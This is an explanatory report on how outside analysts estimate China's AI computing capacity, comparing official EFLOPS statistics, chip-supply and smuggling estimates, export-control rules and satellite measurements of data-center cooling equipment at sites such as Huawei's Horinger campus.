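# Outside observation of AI data-center construction in China and other restricted jurisdictions

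## What outsiders are trying to measure

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses chips specialized for AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Developers train AI models there and run the finished models for users. Chinese sources call such a site an intelligent computing center (智算中心). China has built many of them since 2022, while the United States has restricted exports of the most capable chips to China and a number of other countries.

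Observers outside China want to know how much AI computing capacity the country has, how good the chips are, who uses them and how heavily they are used. No single source answers all of these questions, so observers combine official statistics, satellite images, electricity data, tenders, project approvals and press reports. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports a 15-fold spread in published estimates of China's data-center capacity. Some of that spread comes from missing information, but some probably comes from comparing figures in different units, or figures for buildings with figures for chips.

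### Units of measurement

Observers can often estimate a site's power before anything else. IT power is the electrical power, in megawatts (MW), that the site's computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overhead. Because chips have a rated power, an observer can calculate the number of chips from the IT power, or the IT power from the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the technical guide to the research group's public database, gives the conversion factors. For chips other than Nvidia's, Epoch AI multiplies the rated power by 1.74 to account for the processors, memory and networking around them. Ten thousand chips rated at 1,000 watts each therefore need 17.4 MW of IT power. Likewise, an observer who knows that a building has 17.4 MW of IT power can infer that it holds 10,000 of these chips, provided that the building is full.

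A data center also needs power for cooling. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total power or energy divided by that of its computing equipment, so a site with 17.4 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.4 needs about 24.4 MW in total. Someone who mistakes the 24.4 MW for IT power will estimate that the site has 14,000 chips instead of 10,000. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a PUE at peak of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. China's data centers averaged 1.5 in 2021, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study for an Estonian defense think tank.

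A megawatt of old chips does less work than a megawatt of new ones, so analysts also need a unit of computing. The H100-equivalent (H100e) expresses capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak 8-bit performance. Much AI work can use 8-bit numbers, which are imprecise but fast to compute with. One H100 can perform about two million billion 8-bit operations per second. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, rate Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.76 H100e and Nvidia's newer B200 at about 2.5. The unit measures only peak arithmetic speed, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which also uses it, warns against relying on that speed alone. Two chips with the same peak can differ in their memory, their links to other chips and the software they run.

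Chinese officials prefer to measure computing capacity in EFLOPS, or billion billion arithmetic operations per second. An EFLOPS figure means little without the number format, because a chip can usually perform about twice as many 16-bit operations per second as 32-bit ones. A capacity of 105 EFLOPS at 32 bits is therefore equivalent to about 210 EFLOPS at 16 bits (Strider and SCSP, *China's AI Infrastructure Surge*, 2025). An official total of 268 EFLOPS for September 2024 is at 32 bits, while the 788 EFLOPS given for June 2025 in *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) is at 16 bits, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth in capacity.

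The number format can also double or halve an estimate of how many chips a site has. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* relays a Chinese government statement that Xinjiang has a data center of 24,000 petaflops, and equates this with around 12,000 H100s. That works out to two petaflops per chip, the H100's 8-bit speed. If the officials meant 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs half as fast, the same capacity would take about 24,000 H100s.

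Chinese authorities measure data-center size in standard racks, a unit of server cabinets that does not convert directly to chips. A cabinet of ordinary web servers may hold no AI chips, while one Nvidia GB200 NVL72 cabinet holds 72 GPUs, so an announcement of 10,000 standard racks could describe a major AI site or a video storage facility. Authorities also publish a rack-up rate (上架率), the share of racks that have equipment installed, but filled racks can still sit idle. Effective utilization, the share of the installed chips' capacity that does useful work over time, is a separate number and much harder to determine.

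### From announcement to operation

A data center's capacity passes through four stages. It is planned once the project is announced or approved, built once the structure is complete, equipped once the chips are installed, and operational once they are running. Years can pass between the first stage and the last, and some projects never become operational.

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has parts at every stage of construction. The figures below come from Cottier and Bye, who work with Epoch AI's satellite images, and from Epoch AI's database entry, *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

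| Stage | Huawei's Horinger campus, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Planned | 351 MW of IT power in use by early 2028; one unconfirmed report of up to 50 buildings |
| Built | Four AI buildings with cooling for 286 MW |
| Equipped | About 76% of rack space, on the reported rate for the surrounding district |
| Operational | Three buildings, 170 MW, about 81,000 H100e |

Land clearing began in October 2023. The first AI building was structurally complete by February 2025, and Epoch AI treats it as running from that June. The second had its cooling towers by March 2026, but a crane still stood over it and the images showed no vapor rising from them, so Epoch AI didn't count the building as running until May. A third followed in August. The fourth looked nearly finished in June, and the local government announced a completion filing in September. Epoch AI allows three more months to install the servers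 and expects the building to start up around December.

The gap between built and equipped capacity is the hardest to see from outside. Rooftop cooling equipment indicates how much capacity a building could support. Epoch AI multiplies that figure by the share of racks reported filled across the whole Horinger New Area, which lowers the estimate from 286 MW to about 216 MW once all four buildings are running. If Huawei fills its racks faster or slower than its neighbors, the estimate will be off by the same proportion. Cottier and Bye's 90 percent range for the computing capacity now in operation is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

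National totals are misleading when they combine data centers at different stages of development. Strider, a commercial intelligence firm, and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, identified 207 Chinese AI data centers, of which 106 were operational and 101 only announced. They calculated a total of more than 750 EFLOPS, over seven times the government's 2025 target for AI computing, and took this as a sign that China would beat the target. But more than half of the total, some 395 EFLOPS, came from centers that were not yet running. The rest included partly finished sites at their full planned size, and the two organizations could not separate 16-bit from 32-bit figures. They acknowledge these limitations, which make the total more an upper bound on ambitions than a measurement. They also describe the stages inconsistently, writing in their summary that China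 had built or announced more than 250 AI centers by mid-2024, but in the body of the text that it had begun or completed construction of that many.

Everlyn and colleagues, at the research firm SemiAnalysis, count over 24 gigawatts (GW) of existing data-center capacity in China, about 20 GW more with delivery dates, and about 30 GW of announced projects. Adding the three together would overstate existing capacity roughly threefold. The 24 GW also includes ordinary data centers, so it does not measure AI capacity alone.

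### The build-out

Much of the construction follows a national program called "East Data, West Compute" (东数西算), which the government launched in February 2022. The populous east of China produces most of the demand for computing, while the west has cheap land, cooler weather and plentiful wind and solar power. The program set up eight regional hubs containing ten data-center clusters. Four hubs lie in or near the big urban regions: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Greater Bay Area around Guangdong and Hong Kong, and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four are Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, which take work that can tolerate a delay, such as training models. A 2023 directive called for 60 percent of new computing capacity to be put in the hubs. Hanso reports that direct investment had passed 43.5 billion yuan, about $6 billion, by June 2024. The program covers storage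 and general computing as well as AI, so a hub's size doesn't show how much AI capacity it has.

Local governments carry out most of this, and they compete for it. Shanghai pays a tenth of the rent when companies train large models on computing resources in the city, and Hangzhou set aside 50 million yuan a year to help smaller firms buy computing. Of the 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers that Strider and SCSP linked to AI centers, 77 were government bodies. Officials with an incentive to build did not always have customers, and Hanso cites a Beijing industry association's finding that only 34 to 41 percent of racks in three western clusters were in use.

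The state telecom carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, once held most of the market and still own about a third of national data-center capacity, by Everlyn and colleagues' count. Private technology firms both compete with them and rent from them. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies roughly a fifth of delivered capacity and rents nearly all of it. Because it is not a listed company, it does not publish the kind of accounts that American investors study. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) suggests that Chinese technology companies rely on state-backed centers as much as on their own, which may be one reason they spend so much less than American ones. The ownership of a data center is therefore weak evidence of who uses its chips.

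Inner Mongolia has become the center of the westward move. China Telecom began a data center in Horinger, a county just south of the regional capital Hohhot, in 2011, and the regional government adopted a data-center plan in 2016. China Mobile, Huawei and several state banks followed. Ulanqab, which lies between Hohhot and Beijing and is less than two hours from Beijing by train, drew more private money, including from Apple and the video company Kuaishou, according to Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*. Ma places the country's largest clusters in Inner Mongolia and neighboring Ningxia, where wind and solar farms produce more electricity than the grid can take. He reads the new five-year energy plan as an attempt to use the surplus for computing.

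The scale of construction has grown quickly. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2026 tour of a campus in Ulanqab that is planned to reach 800 MW of IT power. The developer had delivered the first 120 MW within a year, and the rest was still under construction. According to a local report, the surrounding zone had 22 data-center projects and nearly 30,000 workers. The AI developer DeepSeek plans a one-gigawatt site in the region, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. The planned capacity is nearly six times what Huawei has running at Horinger.

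### The export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, has controlled sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's summary, exporters need a license to send such chips to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China, other countries under US arms embargoes and much of the Middle East and Central Asia. The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. All of these are restricted jurisdictions. A license requirement also applies to Chinese companies abroad, because the guidance BIS (2026) issued on May 31 covers any entity that is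 headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose parent company is. The November rule extends this to rented computing. When announcing the rule, BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centers in third countries. The rule covers data centers anywhere that provide such companies with more than a set amount of computing, equivalent to about 760 H100s. BIS can still approve some sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau. One condition in the Federal Register text caps shipments of a product there at half the volume its maker sells for use in the United States.

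### The observers

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed open estimates for individual sites, using satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *AI data centers* page listed 86 sites worldwide in September 2026. Most of the sites are American. By December the group estimated that it covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. SemiAnalysis follows more than 1,000 Chinese facilities building by building and sends people to visit some of them. It sells the full data, which makes its totals hard for others to check.

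Newsrooms tend to work from documents and sources. Bloomberg's investigation of 39 planned centers, which the Tom's Hardware article was based on, drew on Chinese government statements. Reporters also obtain leaked information that satellites can't capture. Among think tanks, the Federation of American Scientists uses satellite images in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, while Hanso reads Chinese policy papers and state media.

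Governments hold evidence that nobody else has. Chinese ministries collect reports from operators and publish selected totals, and US officials see license applications and whatever their intelligence agencies gather. Outsiders do not know how good the US government's information is. ChinaTalk could only hope that Washington secretly keeps a credible estimate of its own.

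## Official statistics and chip-supply estimates of China's total

Several times a year, Chinese officials announce how much AI computing capacity the country has. Outsiders can compare these totals with a separate count of the AI chips that China has made, imported or smuggled. For early 2026, both figures are roughly two million H100e. The data behind each are poor, so the agreement may be partly luck, but it makes a very large error in the official total unlikely.

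### The official series

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees China's telecoms and data centers, publishes the most frequent figures. Vice-minister Xiong Jijun told a conference in August 2025 that China had 788 EFLOPS of AI capacity at the end of June, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). China Daily (2026) reported that Zhang Yunming, also of MIIT, gave a figure of 1,590 EFLOPS for 2025 the following January. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) put the total at 1,882 EFLOPS by the end of March. In July, the ministry told a press conference that capacity was 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June, up 177 percent in a year, according to a transcript by China Electronics News (2026).

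A second agency, the National Data Administration (NDA), publishes a year-end figure in its annual report. Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, reports the NDA's total for the end of 2025 as 1.59 million petaflops at 16 bits, the same as MIIT's 1,590 EFLOPS. The NDA also counted 13.73 million standard racks in use and 42 clusters with at least 10,000 AI chips each.

| Date | AI capacity, EFLOPS | Announced by | H100e, if 16-bit |
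|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | MIIT | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | MIIT and NDA | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT | 2.21 million |
| June 2026 | 2,400 | National Institute of Data Development | 2.43 million |

The last row comes from Hu Jianbo, the head of a state research institute, who spoke at an industry fair in August (Internet Info Agency, 2026). His figure is about 10 percent higher than MIIT's for the same date. The difference of 215 EFLOPS equals about 217,000 H100s, more than two and a half times what Epoch AI thinks Huawei has running at Horinger.

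Hu also said that the eight national hubs held nearly 90 percent of the country's AI capacity. Six months earlier the NDA had put their share at 80 percent. Taken literally, the two statements mean that capacity outside the hubs shrank from about 318 EFLOPS to about 240 while the national total grew by half. Rounding or a change in what officials count could explain the apparent drop.

Figures from before 2025 aren't comparable with later ones. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gave 280 EFLOPS for the end of 2024, but that figure was at 32-bit precision and covered all computing, including ordinary servers.

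### What the officials count

MIIT said in July that it had set up automated national monitoring through its China Computing Power Platform. The NDA has its own platform, which could monitor 857,000 petaflops in December 2025, according to *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025). That is 54 percent of the total the NDA later published for the end of that month. The rest presumably came from reports by operators and local governments, and local governments have reasons to overbuild and to look busy. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that the platform covered 1,129 facilities by June 2026.

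One older national total does have a published method. The *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, by MIIT's think tank CAICT, estimated general-purpose computing from servers alone, not personal computers or phones, and excluded Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. The introduction to the English translation mistakenly gives the result as 135 exabytes, a unit of data rather than computing speed.

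The recent announcements come with less explanation. Officials do not break the total down by type of chip, so readers can't tell how much of it is American or Chinese. They also don't list the owners or say whether a chip must be running to count. In the Chinese texts, "in use" (在用) describes the racks but not the computing total. The 71.4 percent "utilization rate" in Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) also refers to racks, as CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026) makes clear.

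Xinhua's English story and the transcript of the July press conference also omit the number format. But the NDA specified 16-bit for its end-of-2025 total, and MIIT gave the same total for that date, so MIIT's later figures are probably in 16-bit operations too.

### Converting EFLOPS into chips

An H100 has a peak speed of 0.989 petaflops at 16 bits, and an EFLOPS is 1,000 petaflops. The total for June 2026 is therefore equivalent to:

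2,185,000 petaflops ÷ 0.989 petaflops per chip ≈ 2.2 million H100s

If the operators had really reported 8-bit speeds, which are twice as high, the same total would be equivalent to only 1.1 million H100s.

H100e is based on 8-bit speed, but the 16-bit result is still comparable with it. Most of the chips in question, like the H100, are twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so their speed relative to an H100 is the same at either precision.

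Even a figure correctly labeled as 16-bit is ambiguous, because Nvidia also advertises a "sparse" speed, twice the ordinary one, for calculations in which the chip can skip some of the numbers. A data center that reported sparse 16-bit performance would have half as many chips as the conversion suggests.

Whichever reading is right, the total is small compared with American production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 23 million H100e in 2026. At that rate, the company would need about five weeks to match the AI capacity MIIT reported for China in June.

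### Counting the chips

The independent approach ignores the official total and adds up the chips that China has obtained from each source.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest domestic supplier, had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 older 910Bs by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 H100e each, the 910Cs come to about 690,000 H100e. ChinaTalk converts the 910B at about 0.34 H100e, which adds about 200,000. Cottier and Bye also use Epoch AI's sales estimates to work out what is inside the Horinger buildings.

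Analysts can estimate Huawei's production from its components. A 910C needs two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and about eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies them with data, so the scarcer component limits output. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, count more than 2.9 million dies that Huawei got from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of export controls, in addition to those from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. They also count 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung sold seven million of those stacks in the month between the announcement of US controls on HBM and their enforcement. They estimate from these figures that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs.

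Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is almost the same, at 800,000, but other published figures were far lower. McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000. He regarded 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption. Some of the disagreement may be about definitions, since a chip that Huawei assembles in China from Taiwanese dies is only partly made in China. The 805,000 chips amount to about 550,000 H100e, whereas 200,000 chips amount to about 150,000 even if all of them are 910Cs.

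Forecasts from components can also fail when the manufacturer changes the design. Patel and colleagues expected memory supply to limit Huawei's production in 2026, with enough Chinese-made HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They dismissed slower kinds of memory as unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei appears to have designed a new chip, the 950PR, around such memory. Epoch AI now estimates production of 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Half of these are 950PRs, which don't use standard HBM, and another 430,000 are 910Cs that use stockpiled or smuggled memory. The year's output equals about 880,000 H100e.

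By ChinaTalk's count, the other Chinese manufacturers have sold about 1.2 million chips, with a combined computing capacity of only about 204,000 H100e. The total includes 470,000 chips from Alibaba's T-Head, 200,000 from Baidu's Kunlunxin, 170,000 from Cambricon, 160,000 from Hygon, and smaller numbers from five other companies.

The evidence is best for the chips China imported legally, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. ChinaTalk estimates that these chips total about 460,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000. Nearly half of that is 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with US rules and sold to China until April 2025. Each H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, although its fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 at running trained models. Most of the rest is A100s, A800s and 116,000 H800s, which match the H100's arithmetic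 speed.

### The smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are the least certain part of the count. ChinaTalk estimates 452,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reaches this estimate by two methods. One starts from public allegations that chips were diverted on their way to a legitimate buyer or went missing, which total about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI lowers that figure to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that between 10 and 80 percent of diversion has been detected, with a median of 25 percent. The result is about 530,000 H100e.

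The other method starts from the black market inside China. Reporters have found dozens of dealers, and the researchers multiply plausible ranges for the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) and the annual volume of each (204 to 12,000 chips). They add an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which brings the total to about 700,000 H100e. A weighted combination of the two methods gives the 660,000 estimate.

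The two methods' estimates overlap, which is encouraging, but both depend on guesses about what nobody has seen, and a single new case can change the estimates. ChinaTalk's median for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after US prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of a $2.5 billion scheme. The two organizations also disagree about the mix of chips. Epoch AI thinks about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, each of which counts for about 2.5 H100e.

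### How well the totals fit

The Ascend figures run to March 2026, so the official total for that month is the natural one to compare with the count.

| Source of chips | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, to March 2026 | 907,000 | 690,000 |
| Ascend 910B, to March 2026 | 600,000 | 200,000 |
| Other Chinese manufacturers | about 1.2 million | 204,000 |
| Legal imports | about 2 million | 460,000 |
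| Smuggled, to the end of 2025 | 380,000–470,000 | 450,000–660,000 |
| **All sources** | | **2.0–2.2 million** |
| **Official total, March 2026, at 16 bits** | | **1.9 million** |

The official total is slightly lower, as one would expect. Cottier and Bye allow four months between the sale of a Huawei chip and its first use, so many of the chips sold in early 2026 would not have been running by March. Others will have burned out or be sitting in warehouses.

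The count also helps identify the number format MIIT uses. If the ministry's March figure were in 8-bit or sparse operations, it would equal about 950,000 H100s. Even without smuggled chips, the Ascend chips and legal imports total 1.35 million H100e. The ministry is probably counting 16-bit operations, unless China has left a very large share of its chips uninstalled.

The fit is much weaker evidence for the individual rows, because their errors can cancel out. Even if the other rows are correct, the two organizations' ranges for smuggling allow any total from about 1.75 million to 3.2 million H100e. The estimates also share a lot of data. ChinaTalk takes its Huawei and Nvidia figures largely from Epoch AI, and both groups' smuggling models build on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Taken at face value, the table implies that Chinese-designed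 chips provide about half of the country's AI capacity and American chips the other half. This split matters more than the total for judging export controls, and it can't be derived from the official total alone.

All of these figures are based on the chips' specified speeds. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that a 910C delivers about 60 percent of an H100's performance, compared with the 76 percent implied by its specifications. Using their figure would lower the estimate for the 907,000 chips by about 145,000 H100e.

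The growth of the official series is harder to believe than its level. Between June and December 2025 it rose by 802 EFLOPS, equivalent to about 810,000 H100s. For the whole of 2025, Huawei's production was about 550,000 H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that another 480,000 were smuggled in. Six months' share of that total, taken as half, is about 515,000. Other Chinese manufacturers' sales to date total about 204,000, too few to make up the difference, and legal sales of the H20 had stopped in April.

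Some data centers probably installed chips in the autumn that they had bought months earlier. But officials may have begun counting sites they had previously missed, in which case part of the 177 percent annual growth was not new capacity. The market-research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur, which publish their own series, estimated China's total at 725 EFLOPS for 2024 and forecast 1,037 for 2025, according to the journalist Gu. MIIT's figure for the end of 2025 was 53 percent higher than that forecast. By June 2026 the official series had reached almost four-fifths of the 2,782 EFLOPS that IDC expected for 2028, according to Tao.

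The increase in the first half of 2026 is easier to explain. The official total rose by the equivalent of about 600,000 H100s, and Huawei alone would have made the equivalent of about 440,000 in those six months if its output was steady through the year.

ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e includes about one million that Chinese companies rent abroad, which MIIT would have no reason to count. The part inside China was about 1.8 million, which is closer to the official total of 1.6 million at the end of 2025.

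A second ChinaTalk article also reached 2.8 million, by estimating how much computing China's AI services need, but this is weak confirmation. The author estimates that serving users takes 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Assuming chips for this work are busy 55 percent of the time raises that to 431,000, and adding a pool for training models brings the total to about 558,000. He then divides by 20 percent, the share of all China's chips he assumes are working at any moment. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the result would be 5.6 million at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent. The calculation also seems to allow for idle chips twice, since the 558,000 already includes some. Applying the 20 percent only to busy chips, including an average training load of about 34,000, would give roughly 1.4 million.

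### A check on Inner Mongolia

Provincial figures allow a similar test. Inner Mongolia had 277 EFLOPS of AI capacity in May 2026, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026), which draws on state media. At 16-bit precision, that equals about 280,000 H100s. Trivium China calls it roughly 17 percent of the national total, which is correct for the total at the end of 2025, but it would be 15 percent of the March total.

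Satellite estimates of two campuses account for nearly three-fifths of the official figure. Cottier and Bye put Huawei's Horinger campus at 81,000 H100e and think that a campus that the company VNET runs in Ulanqab probably matches or slightly exceeds it, which would bring the two to 160,000 H100e or a little more. These estimates are for November, however, and one of the three Horinger buildings only started up in August, so the share in May would have been lower.

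The remaining 120,000 or so would have to be in the region's other data centers, which is plausible given how many companies have built there. If the 277 EFLOPS were instead in 8-bit operations, the whole region would have had only 140,000 H100e, leaving few or none for companies other than Huawei and VNET. This test is rough, because the 90 percent range for Horinger alone spans more than 100,000 H100e. It could show that a provincial government had tripled its figure, but probably not that it had added a third.

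The investment figures fit less well. Inner Mongolia plans to spend 731.1 billion yuan on computing infrastructure, and Trivium China reports that projects already in operation account for 7.46 percent of this, or about 54.5 billion yuan (nearly $8 billion). Epoch AI estimates that Horinger, with 81,000 H100e, cost $6.4 billion. At the same cost per H100e, $8 billion would buy about 100,000 H100e, around a third of what the region reports. Perhaps the investment total leaves out older data centers or tenants' own servers.

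The same percentage suggests that officials do not count planned machines. If 7.46 percent of the investment has produced 277 EFLOPS, the full plan would yield about 3,700 EFLOPS, well above the total for all of China.

### "Dark compute" and the TOP500

In April 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that China might have a "dark pool" of computing power thousands of times larger than its public reports suggested. Reprints included The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). The story compared MIIT's published total for March, 1,882 EFLOPS, with China's entries in the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The 6,000-fold ratio implies that those entries added up to about 0.3 EFLOPS.

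The two numbers aren't directly comparable because the TOP500 ranks supercomputers on a 64-bit benchmark, which suits scientific simulation, while MIIT's total is probably in 16-bit operations. The article acknowledges this and estimates that the official total would be between 120 and 230 EFLOPS by the TOP500's standard. That alone reduces the ratio from 6,000 to between about 400 and 700. The adjustment is crude because chips differ in how much faster they run at 16 bits than at 64. An H100 is about 15 times as fast, whereas the processors in LineShine, a new Chinese supercomputer in Shenzhen, are only four times as fast.

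Most of the remaining gap exists because institutions enter their machines in the TOP500 voluntarily, and few companies submit commercial AI data centers. The same comparison would also give the United States an enormous dark pool. Cottier and Bye estimate that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger, which would give Colossus 2 roughly 1,100 EFLOPS at 16 bits. El Capitan, the American machine at the top of the November 2025 list, scored 1.8 EFLOPS. The "current estimates" in the headline that concern AI capacity, such as IDC's and ChinaTalk's, differ from the official total by tens of percent.

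China keeps its supercomputers more secret than it used to. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, told the South China Morning Post in 2023 that China had stopped submitting details of its most advanced machines as political tensions and US export controls increased. Chinese institutions had previously been enthusiastic participants. The fastest Chinese system on the November 2025 list scored below 0.1 EFLOPS, and Dongarra thought the country probably had much faster ones. Without those submissions, outsiders lack measured results for these machines. A machine has to complete the benchmark to be ranked, whereas MIIT's totals appear to be sums of peak speeds. But the missing submissions have little effect on estimates of AI capacity, because most of the data centers that MIIT counts would not have been on the list.

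## Satellite images of individual sites

Official totals do not show where China's AI chips are. Analysts can use satellite images to estimate how many are in individual buildings. The chips themselves are not visible, but they turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat usually stands on the roof or next to the building. Epoch AI measures this equipment, estimates how much power the hardware it cools could use, and infers the number and type of chips inside. The power estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The chip estimates are less reliable because they depend on assumptions about what the owner has installed.

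### Finding a data center

Analysts usually find a site by searching an area named in other sources, rather than by scanning a whole country. Epoch AI starts with company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media, which may name only a city or county. Its researchers then search the area in Google Earth and in images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite whose pictures are free and frequent but low in resolution. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes come across other sites during a search, as when they were looking for a Meta data center in an Ohio business park and found new ones belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

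From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory, so the researchers look for a combination of features. Cooling equipment appears as rectangular units with fans on top that sometimes look like dark holes. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row along the side of the building. The researchers also look for the substation that connects the site to the grid. American substations are usually open gray slabs covered with boxes and cables. Chinese operators often put a building around theirs, so only the cables coming out of it identify it.

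Sentinel-2 images are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and when roofs went up. To examine the cooling equipment, Epoch AI buys sharper images from companies such as Vantor and Airbus, or orders new ones. Counting the fans on a single cooling unit requires images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

The two most common kinds of equipment are air-cooled chillers, which are refrigeration machines that blow heat out through rows of fans, and cooling towers, which evaporate water. Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity correlates strongly with features visible from above: the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. It has separate models for chillers and towers. The calculation is then:

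IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computing equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. It must be between 1 and the site's peak PUE.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. Epoch AI could check this against a permit that listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for Google, so this much cooling could support 175 to 210 MW of IT power.

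The match in Omaha is unusually good. According to the manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to double the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI says it has not seen errors that large in practice. It obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and both estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's result was between 77 and 118 percent of that value. The group concludes that 80 percent of its power estimates will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A building estimated at 100 MW would therefore have an 80 percent chance of being between 71 and 140 MW.

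The model's error at a new site is probably somewhat larger than Epoch AI reports, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data it used to measure the error. Outsiders have also done little to check the model. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has published a satellite study, but it draws on Epoch AI's data, and its author had worked on Epoch AI's project.

The cooling model can give badly wrong estimates when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI initially mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building that size. The model also does not cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside but can each house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips need more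 power per square meter. Until then, analysts could mistake a large Chinese AI data center with a similar design for something else.

Because of these failures, Epoch AI prefers several kinds of evidence for the same site. It has six sources for the power of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, including the substations, the gas turbines and direct reports. The resulting estimates range from 139 to 190 MW of total power per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. But it relies mainly on the cooling for Huawei's campus at Horinger.

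### From power to chips

Satellite images don't show which chips a building contains, so Epoch AI infers them from the building's owner and opening date. It keeps estimates of which companies own which chips, and usually assumes that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. For instance, it assumes that a Microsoft building that opened in the spring of 2025 contains Nvidia B200s. It then estimates the number of chips from the building's IT power and the chips' rated power, and converts that number to H100e.

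The type of chip assumed can change a capacity estimate more than any error in counting fans. Alibaba has been fitting new chillers to six buildings at its campus in Zhangbei, Hebei province. Around June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the campus had about 130,000 H100e as of that January. A copy of Epoch AI's dataset that Globaïa (2026) made on September 4 lists only 32,000 for the same date, based on 213,000 Nvidia H20s with 169 MW of IT power. Epoch AI had probably changed its assumption about the chips, since an H20 counts for only 0.15 H100e. The drop exaggerates the difference in useful capacity because, as ChinaTalk points out, H100e understates how well the H20 runs finished models.

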